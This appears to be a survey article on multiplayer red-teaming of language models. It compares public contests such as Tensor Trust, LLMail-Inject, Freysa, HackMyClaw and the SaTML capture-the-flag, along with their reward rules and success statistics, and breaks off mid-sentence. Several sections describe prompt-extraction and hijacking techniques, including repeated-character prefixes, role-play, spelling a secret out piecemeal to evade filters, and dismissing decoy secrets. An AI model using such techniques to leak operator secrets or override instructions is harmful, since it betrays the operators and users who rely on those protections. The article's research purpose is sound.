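# Multiplayer red-teaming: many people attacking one deployed language model

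## What it means for many people to attack one language model

Multiplayer red-teaming tests a language model, or a product built on one, by letting many people attack it under common rules. The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy to find its own side's weak points before a real enemy does. The attackers may be strangers on the internet, contestants competing for a prize or colleagues in one laboratory. They usually try to make the model give a forbidden answer, reveal a secret or take an unauthorised action. Some of these contests now recur. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public arena for one class of attack in the last quarter of 2025 and several more times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

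In a hypothetical case, a hotel puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot's instructions contain a password for staff discounts and an order not to reveal it to anyone. The hotel then invites 500 strangers to try to make the chatbot reveal the password.

### The target and the attacks on it

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The company that developed the model fixed its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, during training. The hotel is the operator, which rents the model and adapts it, mainly by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's messages. The hotel may also attach tools, which are functions the model can call to look up a booking or send an email, and a memory, which holds notes from earlier conversations. Separate programs called filters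 may block suspicious input or output.

The 500 strangers attack a target, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and memory. The target's attack surface is every point where an outsider's input can change its output or actions. The chat window is one such point. If the chatbot also summarises guest reviews and reads incoming mail, the reviews and the mailbox are others.

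A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A stranger who gets the hotel's chatbot to write a fraudulent bank letter has jailbroken it, though the hotel's instructions never mentioned bank letters. Prompt injection is input that overrides the instructions of the operator or the user. It is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if the attacker hides it in material the model reads, such as a guest review the chatbot later summarises for somebody else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction to two papers, one by Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and one by Greshake and colleagues (2023).

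Secret extraction is the goal of getting the target to reveal information that its operator told it to keep secret. A stranger may pursue the hotel's password through the chat window or through a planted review. A thief could also gain access without the password. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) studied a web game in which players guarded simulated bank accounts with written instructions to a model. It distinguishes prompt extraction, which makes the model reveal enough for an attacker to guess the access code, from prompt hijacking, which makes the model grant access without the code.

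Not all researchers make these distinctions. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early worldwide contest, groups prompt injection and jailbreaking together as "prompt hacking". *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, compared the categories in 44 earlier classifications and found that they sort attacks by different criteria. Some use how the attacker builds the text, while others also consider the route by which it arrives. Counts of "prompt injections" from two studies may therefore cover different acts.

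### Four things that players can share

Saying that 500 people attack "one shared model" could mean that they share the weights, the configured target, the target's state or their own findings.

Deployments can share only the model's weights, as when ten hotels rent the same model and each writes a system prompt with its own password. The strangers then spread out over the ten hotels. A trick that exploits a tendency of the model may work at several of them. Researchers call it transfer when an attack found on one target also works on another. But one hotel's password is useless at the next, and if a manager forgets to write a clause, only that hotel's chatbot is exposed. Tensor Trust had this structure, with every player writing a different defence for the same OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

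Suppose all 500 strangers attack the first hotel's chatbot. They face the same instructions, tools and password, but each opens a new conversation that contains nothing the others wrote. This is a fresh-session target, and it is the same for the last stranger as for the first. Contest organisers have good reason to prefer it because it keeps attempts comparable. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest built around a simulated email assistant. At the levels where the assistant searched a mailbox, the contest added each attacker's email "in a stateless way", so that it left nothing behind for the next player. In the payment game described in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), every session was an independent attempt by one participant.

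Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same message can fail in one fresh session and succeed in another. Toyer and colleagues turned the randomness down as far as the setting allowed, but players who had the correct access code still sometimes had to enter it more than once.

People can attack the same model without knowing how it is set up. Its operator may keep the system prompt secret or show it to them. In Freysa, a November 2024 game, people paid to message an agent that could release a pot of money. Willison points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect the agent's system prompt and source code.

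If the hotel gives its chatbot one memory for all visitors, one visitor's messages can affect how it responds to another. For example, stranger 12 falsely mentions that the hotel has a new night manager, and the chatbot saves a note of it. Two days later, stranger 300 claims to be the night manager and asks for the password. The note supports this claim, even though the two strangers have never communicated. The chatbot is a shared-state target, meaning that its conversation, inbox or memory carries traces of earlier players' messages to later ones. These traces can also make attacks harder, because two hundred clumsy attempts may leave a note that somebody is trying to get passwords. The order of the attempts matters in both cases, so attempt 300 is not a repetition of attempt 12.

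HackMyClaw, a public challenge to make an email assistant disclose a secret file, was of this type. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, its organiser, Irarrázaval (2026), describes a single agent that kept a memory while receiving everyone's mail. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) was also a study of this type, in which twenty researchers probed agents that had lasting memory, email accounts and access to shared chat channels. Freysa is harder to classify because SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a second-hand summary of the project, describes the agent as learning "from all historical interactions" but doesn't explain how. All players certainly faced the same message price, which rose with every message anyone sent, and played for the same pot, which grew with the fees.

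Attackers can share what they find with each other. If stranger 40 posts on a forum that the chatbot gives longer answers when asked for a poem, stranger 41 can start from there, even though the chatbot keeps no memory of earlier conversations. People can also use findings from one hotel's chatbot against another's, whereas a memory file stays with one hotel. Players of the game Tensor Trust could study successful attacks on their own accounts and reuse the useful parts against other players. In the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants could adapt a strategy that worked against one model for use on the next. They warn that this may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

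These arrangements can be combined freely. If the 500 strangers attack a fresh-session target and never compare notes, the event amounts to 500 separate attacks in the same week. Nobody can build on anybody else's work, so their findings come from the number and variety of people taking part.

### Who gains from a success

In a solo attack, one person works without access to other attackers' attempts or findings. Suppose the ten hotels hire one tester, allow her 20 messages per chatbot and pay her €100 for every password she obtains. If she obtains three, she earns €300, regardless of what anyone else does.

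Under competitive rules, one player's success lowers another's reward. The hotel might pay €1,000 to the first stranger who sends in the password and nothing to the other 499. A stranger who has half a method is then better off keeping it secret. The rules published on hackmyclaw (2026), the challenge's own site, were similar. The first person to extract the secret won the whole prize, and the rules allowed participants to share techniques after the contest ended. The public log showed who had written and when, but not what they wrote.

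A red-teaming contest can have several winners. In the contest behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Gray Swan divided its prize money by total successes, by speed and by who broke something first. One player's success left the target open to everybody else but could push them down the ranking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a more directly competitive rule, a $200 prize for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, which a rival could "steal" with a shorter one. Schulhoff and colleagues also took points off for length. Such rules shape the attacks that researchers later analyse. A real thief has no reason to be brief unless the chat window limits message length, so a collection of prize-winning prompts will contain more short ones than thieves would write.

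Cooperative rules reward players for pooling findings. The ten hotels could pay €1,000 into a common pot for each different password that anyone obtains, then divide the pot equally among the 500 strangers. Eight passwords would earn each stranger €16. A stranger with half a method would then gain by posting it at once, because someone else may have the other half. The rule's weakness is that a stranger who never sends a message also collects €16.

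Many events mix cooperation and competition. HackAPrompt allowed groups of up to four, and LLMail-Inject ranked teams on a live leaderboard, so players cooperated with teammates and competed against other teams. The researchers in *Agents of Chaos* had a common purpose and were not scored. They took part voluntarily and combined their cases in one paper.

### Two ways to count successes

Suppose the 500 strangers each send 20 messages, spread over the ten hotels. Twenty of the 10,000 messages succeed, and together they expose the passwords of eight hotels.

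The attempt success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts:

20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2%

The break rate is the share of targets or tasks that at least one attempt defeated:

8 ÷ 10 = 80%

Both figures are correct, but they are useful in different situations. If a hotel's password has been posted on a forum, the secret is lost even though 998 of every 1,000 messages failed, so the break rate is the better guide. If each success instead cost the hotel one free night, the hotel would want to know how often attempts succeed, because its losses would grow with every success.

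More attempts affect the two measures differently. If the strangers send another 10,000 messages and succeed equally often, the attempt success rate stays at 0.2%, while the break rate can stay the same or rise but cannot fall. A break rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The attempt success rate, in turn, doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Thirteen of the twenty might be at one careless hotel and one at each of seven others, or a single stranger might have sent the same text to all eight.

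Published success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. If the strangers test their messages in private and submit only 40 for judging, the same 20 successes give a rate of 50%. Schulhoff and colleagues separated the prompts that players tried in a practice area from those they entered in the contest, and reported a rate for each. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates and counted every remaining try, whether or not the player asked for a judgement. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divides by the number of user sessions, each of which may contain several messages, and uses "attack success rate" both for this rate and for the share of forbidden behaviours that attackers managed to produce.

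Red-teaming also needs a definition of a successful attack. A chatbot fails if it prints the hotel's password, but offering a rhyme for the password may give away as much. Toyer and colleagues acknowledge that their test for the exact code misses such hints. When the target can take actions, the definition can include more steps. In LLMail-Inject, an attack had to reach the model, evade the defences and cause a tool call with the right details. Dziemian and colleagues usually required both a harmful action and a final reply that gave the user no sign of it.

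Uchibeke separates such steps in the most detail. His analysis records whether the agent requested a payment, whether the payment went through, whether a policy check allowed it, whether the recipient was on the approved list, and whether money reached a recipient the policy did not permit. The live game awarded a win when a payment went through. Several of its levels allowed payments to approved recipients, so by that test alone a permitted transfer would count as a successful attack.

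Shapira and colleagues argue, correctly, that a single concrete counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. But they do not estimate a rate, so an operator cannot tell from their cases how often to expect such failures.

The main events differ on all these points.

| Event | What the players shared | Who gained from a success | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, Schulhoff and colleagues | Three models and ten task templates, fresh for each prompt; findings within teams | The team, through its place on a leaderboard | The model printed a set phrase or a hidden key |
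| Tensor Trust, Toyer and colleagues | One model's weights behind many player-written targets; findings, through attacks on a player's own account | The attacker, who took part of the defender's balance | The model printed "access granted" |
| LLMail-Inject, Abdelnabi and colleagues | The same email assistants, fresh for each attack; findings within teams | The team, with more for early solutions and hard levels | An undetected email caused the specified tool call |
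| Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | The same configured agents, in separate sessions | The player, by number, speed and priority of successes | The agent broke a stated policy |
| APort Vault, Uchibeke | One payment agent at five policy levels, in independent sessions | The player, with prizes at the three hardest levels | The simulated bank completed a payment |
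| Freysa, Willison | One agent with public instructions, a common price and a common pot; shared message history uncertain | The first player to succeed | The agent called the tool that released the pot |
| HackMyClaw, hackmyclaw | One agent with one inbox and one memory | The first player to succeed | The player obtained the contents of the secret file |
| Agents of Chaos, Shapira and colleagues | Agents with lasting memory, email and common chat channels | The research group, which published its cases jointly | One documented failure with consequences for security or safety |

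## Why many attackers can find what one attacker misses

The hotel could hire one tester to send 100 messages to its chatbot, or ask 100 strangers to send one message each. Which plan is more likely to expose the password depends on how much the attackers differ and what they learn from the chatbot and each other.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose attacker i succeeds on a share p_i of her attempts and makes n_i attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p_i, so all her attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^(n_i). The target survives only if every attacker fails. Multiplying these probabilities over all attackers, which the symbol ∏ stands for, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that somebody succeeds:

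P(at least one success) = 1 − ∏ (1 − p_i)^(n_i)

For example, if one attacker makes 5 attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, and another makes 20 attempts, each with a 1% chance, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5 × 0.99^20, or about 52%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the same formula with one attempt per query and call the result "aggregate risk".

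The multiplication is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change another's chance of success. Attempts on a fresh-session target are close to independent, but attempts on a shared-state target are not. Independence also fails if the operator repairs the target partway through, or if attackers adjust their attempts to what has already happened.

Now suppose that the hotel can draw on 1,000 people. Ten of them succeed on 10% of their attempts and the other 990 never succeed, but the hotel doesn't know who is who. If it picks one person at random and lets her make 100 attempts, it has a 1% chance of picking an able attacker. An able attacker almost certainly succeeds within 100 attempts, so the chance of a break is:

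0.01 × (1 − 0.9^100) ≈ 1%

If the hotel instead picks 100 people at random for one attempt each, every attempt has a 1% chance of coming from an able attacker and then a 10% chance of working, which makes 0.1%. The chance of a break is:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

This treats each pick as a separate draw from the 1,000. If the hotel never picks the same person twice, the figure is 9.6%.

Both plans have the same expected attempt success rate, 0.1 successes per 100 attempts, but the crowd is almost ten times as likely to break the target. A single tester finds nothing in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case she succeeds about ten times, although the first success already exposed the password.

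If all 1,000 people had the same 0.1% chance, either plan would break the target 9.5% of the time, so the crowd's advantage in this model comes entirely from the differences between people. In general, the chance that one random person fails all n attempts is the average of (1 − p)^n over the population. That average is never lower than (1 − average p)^n, because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p. For two or more attempts, the two are equal only if everybody has the same p.

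More attempts don't help a tester who can't break the target. Only ten of the 1,000 people can, each with a 10% chance per attempt, so one tester picked at random has only about a 1% chance of success, even with 10,000 attempts. One attempt from each of the 1,000 people has a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance. The hotel needs the crowd because it can't identify the able attackers in advance; if it could, one of them would be enough.

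Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws in their software, offer some evidence that different people find different flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne. The number of bugs found in a programme grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bugs. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues see this as support for an earlier theory by Brady and colleagues that every tester finds bugs others miss because each has their own skills and habits.

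The exponent is weaker evidence. If a product has a fixed stock of bugs, more people will find the same ones as the crowd grows, so doubling the crowd should less than double the number of distinct bugs found. An exponent above 1 may mean that large, popular products contain more bugs and also attract more researchers. Comparing programme totals does not show whether this or the size of the crowd explains the exponent.

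Forbidden requests also differ in difficulty, which affects how quickly repeated attempts succeed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied automated attacks that try each harmful request N times. They modelled how the chance of success per attempt varies across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls in proportion to N^(−α), where a smaller α means that more requests have chances close to zero. With α = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves this share. If every request instead had the same 1% chance, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts would reduce the share from 37% to 0.004%.

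Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method trailed another at a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also attributes slow average progress to a long tail of problems with very small chances of success. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same slow pattern for weak attacks but a much faster, exponential one for strong attacks. These studies don't measure how much human attackers differ, but the same mathematics applies if people take the place of requests.

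### Learning and copying

The example leaves out that a persistent attacker can learn from the chatbot's replies which requests it refuses and which it partly answers, and adapt her next message. Some attacks also need a long conversation, which is impossible for 100 people who send one message each.

Suppose one attacker has a 0.1% chance of breaking the target on her first attempt, and that chance rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, reaching 10% on the hundredth. She then has a 99.5% chance of breaking it within 100 attempts. If a hundred strangers each make only a first attempt, at 0.1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. The learning rate is invented, and a real attacker may learn nothing or spend all her attempts on an approach that cannot work. Still, an organiser who wants the benefits of a crowd should let each person try more than once.

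Attackers can copy a trick that one person has found. If someone posts a trick that works on 10% of attempts, and others use it in the next 100 attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. This is very useful to thieves who want the passwords of many similar hotels. It is less useful to a hotel that wants a list of its chatbot's weak points, because the hotel learns of only one weak point however many times the same trick succeeds.

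Attackers can also copy an idea before anyone has succeeded with it, and this may prevent a success. Suppose each idea has a 5% chance of working on the chatbot, and an idea that works does so every time. If a hundred people try a hundred unrelated ideas, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If they all try the same promising idea from a forum, the probability is 5%, because their attempts either all succeed or all fail.

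Automated attackers can narrow their search in a similar way. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another and rewarded the attacker only for success. He measured variety by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distance between the lists for attacks on the same forbidden request. After 24 updates, the attackers in three runs retained 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's variety. The share of test requests on which the first attack worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. In the last training rounds, requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals accounted for 63% of successes, up from 14% in the first rounds.

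The narrowing may be partly due to the attacks growing longer. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attackers retained 68% to 72% of the variety. He also decided to end the training after seeing interim results, so the stated margins of error are probably too narrow. The experiment is only an analogy for a crowd, because its attacker was a single model pushed in the same direction by a single reward, whereas people start with different knowledge and can decide to try something nobody else is trying.

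### How rewards change the search

Rewards affect whether people share their findings and whether they look for new ones. A single prize encourages people to keep their findings to themselves. This preserves variety, since nobody can copy a method that hasn't been posted, but it also means that two strangers who each have half of a working method never combine them. If the contest closes at the first success, the hotel learns about one weak point and has no idea how many others there are.

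Someone who has already found a bug may delay reporting it. Maillart and colleagues describe Ozment's proposal for a reward that rises steadily until somebody reports the bug, paid only to the first person to report it. The rise compensates researchers for the growing difficulty of finding the next bug, but it also gives anyone who already has one a reason to wait. The risk that a rival will report it first has to offset that incentive.

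Suppose the reward starts at €1,000 and rises by €100 a day, and a rival has a 5% chance of reporting the same bug on any given day. Waiting another day pays as long as 95% of the next day's reward exceeds today's, which is true until the reward reaches €1,900. The finder therefore waits nine days to report the bug. If the rival's daily chance is 10%, waiting pays only while the reward is below €900, so the finder should report at once. A larger crowd can lead finders to report sooner by making waiting riskier. Freysa players faced a related choice, since the pot and the message fee both grew as they waited.

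Team rewards remove the reason to hide findings but weaken the reason to search. In the hotels' common pot, another password adds €1,000, which gives each of the 500 strangers €2. If finding it takes a day that one of them values at €100, she won't search, even though the group would have gained €900 overall. In a team of four, her share would be €250, so the day would be worthwhile. Small competing teams therefore keep some of the benefits of sharing while giving each member a larger share of the reward for what she finds.

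An organiser can also pay for novelty, for instance €500 for the first success with each new technique and nothing for repeats. This makes copying unprofitable and encourages people to try parts of the attack surface that nobody has tested. Tava cites several automated attack systems that similarly reward an attack for differing from earlier ones. But somebody has to judge what is new, and players will present small variations as new techniques. Players also have no reason to check how often known techniques work, so the results provide little information about success rates. A prize for the shortest successful prompt does less to encourage novelty, because a player can win it by trimming an attack that already works.

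Contests also compete for people's time. In the HackerOne data, the reward for each further bug in a programme rose, but the chance of finding one fell faster. Maillart and colleagues estimate that a researcher's expected payoff from the k-th bug fell as k^(−0.45) within one programme but rose slightly, as k^0.19, across all programmes. Researchers could therefore expect to earn more by moving to another programme, and existing programmes received fewer reports in months when new ones opened. On the fitted curve, a programme received about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first. If few reports arrive in a contest's final month, the attackers may have left while the target still has weak points. Maillart and colleagues advise organisers to put more effort into recruiting newcomers than into keeping people who have already done well.

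### Reading a contest's results

After a contest, an organiser may want to know whether the players have found most of the techniques that work. Suppose they had 100 successes, and five techniques appear exactly once among them. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, divides the number of techniques seen once by the number of successes:

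5 ÷ 100 = 5%

This is the estimated chance that the next success will use a technique that nobody has used successfully before. The estimate works because a success picked at random from the 100 has a 5% chance of being the only example of its technique, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the formal definition, which assumes that all observations are independent draws from one distribution.

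The estimate is rough with so few successes. A repeat of the same contest could easily produce three or eight techniques seen once. The estimate also depends on how the organiser sorts attacks into techniques. If she counts every change of wording as a new technique, nearly all of them will appear once, and the estimate will approach 100%. Copying lowers the estimate, because a popular trick fills the sample with repeats even if many other techniques would work. A contest with a single success gives an estimate of 1 ÷ 1, or 100%, but the organiser has learned almost nothing about the remaining techniques.

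Software testers already use the method. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as the discovery of species and uses Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next test input will reveal something new. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) makes the same kind of estimate for each of several experts, to judge who is likely to find something new if asked next. A red-teaming organiser could do the same when deciding whom to invite back. Counting successes alone could favour someone who repeats one trick over someone who has fewer successes but is still finding new tricks.

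According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when a test has found no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because an error would itself be something new. For a language model, an organiser would have to count any success as new, even one with a familiar technique, because a model can refuse a request nineteen times and comply on the twentieth. The bound is often loose. If 200 techniques each appear exactly once among 10,000 failed attempts, it is 2%.

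A simpler calculation, the rule of three, usually gives a tighter bound. If the true success rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. If all n attempts fail, the organiser can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 failures, the bound is 0.03%.

The bound applies to further attempts of the same kind, by the same mix of people, against the same target. It also requires the attempts to be independent. HackMyClaw, which ended with no successes, did not meet this condition because its agent remembered earlier mail. If players also copied each other, 10,000 messages might contain only a few hundred separate ideas, and dividing 3 by 10,000 would give far too much confidence.

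Even a correct bound on the average success rate does not limit the best attacker's success rate. If each of the 1,000 people in the earlier example makes one attempt, there is a 35% chance that all of them fail. The hotel would then conclude that the success rate per attempt is below 0.3%. That would be true, since the average is 0.1%, but any of the ten able attackers could come back and expect to succeed within about ten attempts.

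### From a contest to a deployment

A low success rate for attacks can still mean many failures once a model is widely used. If 3,000 attempts produce no success, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the success rate, which would allow up to 1,000 successes among a million similar attempts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test.

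Jones and colleagues forecast the risk in deployment by measuring how close each test query comes to causing a failure. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of causing one, which is useful to know even if the test recorded only a refusal. They transform these probabilities so that the highest ones lie roughly on a straight line, fit the line to the top ten, and extend it to the larger number of queries expected in deployment. In tests on models from 2024, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

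Forecasts from a small test assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. Even with the same distribution, a small test can lack the kind of attack that matters most. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, demonstrated this with a model that had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong, machine-optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts contains none of them about 87% of the time, since 0.9968^44 ≈ 0.87, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. The forecast is then too low because it reflects only the ordinary prompts. The method also underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. For the same reason, a small red team can lack the rare skilled attacker that a larger group would include.

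Another approach starts from what users have already written. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a kind of misbehaviour with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

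The simulation covers ordinary use well, but it can reveal only failures that earlier users' messages trigger. Williams and colleagues themselves regard adversarial tests as necessary for rare, severe cases, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation loses resolution as events become rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses rarity by creating an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then using it to estimate how often the original would. This can show that a query which looks safe after a hundred refusals will draw a harmful output once in a million tries, but somebody still has to think of the query.

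## Games in which players write defences and attack each other

In some red-teaming games, players write defences as well as attack those of other players. Attackers then face many different defences, and defenders can respond to the attacks they see. Two games of this type released their data: Tensor Trust, from 2023, and a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security. Both used models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are only of historical interest.

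### How Tensor Trust works

Each player has an account at a simulated bank and protects it with three pieces of text: an opening defence, an access code and a closing defence. For example, the opening might tell the model that it guards a vault, the code might be "blue heron", and the closing might repeat that only this code opens the vault. The game places the code between the two defences and sends all three to the model. The player can save the account only if the model replies "access granted".

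An attacker then chooses an account and types a message, which the game inserts where the code would go. The attacker sees the model's reply but not the defences around the message. If the model replies "access granted", the attacker takes a fraction of the defender's balance. Otherwise, the defender earns a small sum.

The access code stops players from winning with a model that refuses everything. Toyer and colleagues wanted defences to meet the same requirement as a real product, which has to keep working for its customers. Many players wrote the code into their own defence, so an attacker could make the model repeat the defence and then enter the code. This made prompt extraction a common alternative to prompt hijacking.

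The full data contain 563,349 attacks (294,680 distinct) and 118,377 defences (95,706 distinct). Players could later choose Claude Instant or PaLM to guard their accounts, but the published analysis covers only the first 127,000 attacks and 46,000 defences, all made with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What the attackers tried

Toyer and colleagues sorted 3,912 successful attacks with software that groups texts by vocabulary, then merged the groups by hand into 16 classes. They call the counts very rough. In the largest class, with 374 attacks, the attacker asked or ordered the model to reveal the prompt or grant access. Another 304 attacks began with long runs of repeated characters, which made the model more likely to disregard the opening defence. In 221, the attacker told the model to start with a set phrase, often its usual refusal, and then print the prompt. Attackers also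 claimed that the earlier text was ambiguous (193) or gave the model new instructions (161). Attacks in smaller classes used requests for computer code, role-play, or a rare word fragment that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat. Many attacks combined two classes, one to neutralise the opening defence and another to produce the words the attacker wanted.

The popular classes of attack changed over nine weeks. Most players began with direct requests, moved to a role-play in which the model was a talking door with a new code, and then adopted the rare fragment. Players copied attacks that had beaten their own defences, and could test new defences against them. Toyer and colleagues observed that a successful method tended to spread until most active accounts could resist it. A large class may therefore reflect one good idea that many people copied.

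### Whether the attacks worked elsewhere

Toyer and colleagues turned the data into two benchmarks, one with 775 hijacking attacks and one with 569 extraction attacks, each attack paired with a defence. They reduced 39,371 distinct defences to 3,839 by removing near-duplicates, defences with long access codes and defences that failed to accept the correct code on at least two of three reference models. They then paired defences and attacks at random and kept the pairs in which the attack worked on at least two of the same three models. Finally, they removed unsuitable pairs by hand.

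The benchmarks measure how often a model resists the attack and how often it accepts the correct code. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the reference models, and four models that played no part in the selection were:

| Model | Hijacking attacks resisted | Correct codes accepted (hijacking set) | Extraction attacks resisted | Correct codes accepted (extraction set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.4% | 89.2% | 12.3% | 91.1% |
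| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 89.5% |
| Claude 2 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 66.1% | 19.1% | 44.9% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 50.1% | 45.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor resistance partly reflects how the attacks were selected. GPT-4 is a better test of transfer, and 16% of the hijacking attacks and 31% of the extraction attacks worked on it. These rates probably overstate how well a typical Tensor Trust attack transfers, because the researchers had discarded attacks that worked on only one reference model.

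The small Llama model's apparent security is misleading, because it often refused to follow instructions from either side and accepted fewer than one in five correct codes. The larger Llama model was much worse at resisting extraction than hijacking, possibly because its long, helpful refusals revealed parts of the defence.

Attacks transferred unevenly to the commercial products of 2023. Toyer and colleagues adapted three promising attacks to request a joke that ChatGPT, Claude and Bard normally refused to tell, and tried ten wordings of the request. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, but the other two did no better than irrelevant text. The researchers had to add their own jailbreaks to obtain dangerous instructions from other products.

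### The SaTML capture-the-flag

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that separated defence from attack. In a capture-the-flag contest, a team proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. Here the flag was a random six-character secret in the system prompt of either GPT-3.5 Turbo or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

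In the defence phase, a team could submit one defence for each model. Each defence included text placed after the secret in the system prompt, and the team could add two filters. One was a Python program that received the model's reply and the secret and could change the reply. The other was an instruction to a language model to edit the reply. The text, the program and the instruction were each limited to 512 characters.

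A defence also had to leave the model useful. The organisers tested the defended models on questions from two academic benchmarks, held trial conversations with them, and reserved the right to exclude defences that made the model give very short answers or stop answering after a few questions. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences that 39 teams submitted.

The attack phase began with reconnaissance, when teams could hold unlimited conversations with each defence, which guarded a practice secret. For the scored attempts, the organisers fixed a new secret, deducted points for every conversation and allowed ten guesses.

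Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, a break rate of 100%. Only 5,461 of the 137,063 conversations succeeded, an attempt success rate of 4%. Both figures include reconnaissance. Many conversations were small variations on earlier ones, and there were only 40,878 distinct first messages.

The contest had 163 registered teams, of which 65 attacked and 35 extracted at least one secret. Attackers succeeded in 610 (51%) of the 1,186 combinations of team and defence they tried. This figure is more relevant than the 4% to an operator who expects a persistent attacker, although teams chose which defences to attack and may have avoided those that looked difficult.

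Longer conversations succeeded more often. The published shares imply that about 3% of conversations with one attacker message succeeded, compared with about 11% of those with four to seven. Some of this difference may arise because attackers were more likely to continue conversations that were going well.

### What the winners had in common

All three winning defences put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys and used a Python filter to remove the real secret and simple variants of it. Two also changed the capitalisation of the reply, so that an attacker who obtained the six characters still wouldn't know which were capitals. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language-model filter could then restore normal capitalisation in ordinary text. The third defence told the model that revealing the secret was harmful and illegal, which was meant to trigger the refusals its developer had trained into it.

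Six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 Turbo followed defensive instructions better. Hestia, one of the winning teams, suggested that this was because GPT-3.5 Turbo, once an attack worked on it, could also follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret from the filters. The team suggested that Llama 2 leaked the secret more easily, but usually in a form close to the original, which a filter could catch.

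The winning attackers started with general methods and adapted them to each defence. They described the secret indirectly to avoid forbidden words, and asked for its characters separately, in forms that a filter for the whole string would miss. When they suspected decoys, they collected the decoys and told the model to ignore them. Two of the three teams also opened some conversations with harmless questions.

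Some filters helped attackers by responding differently when the model's reply contained the true secret, which let a team confirm a suspected secret without using one of its ten guesses. Experience as a defender probably helped too. The teams Hestia and WreckTheLine finished in the top three for both attack and defence, and participants often assumed, correctly, that other teams would build defences like their own.

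### How scoring chooses the opponents

In the SaTML contest, a team that extracted a secret received:

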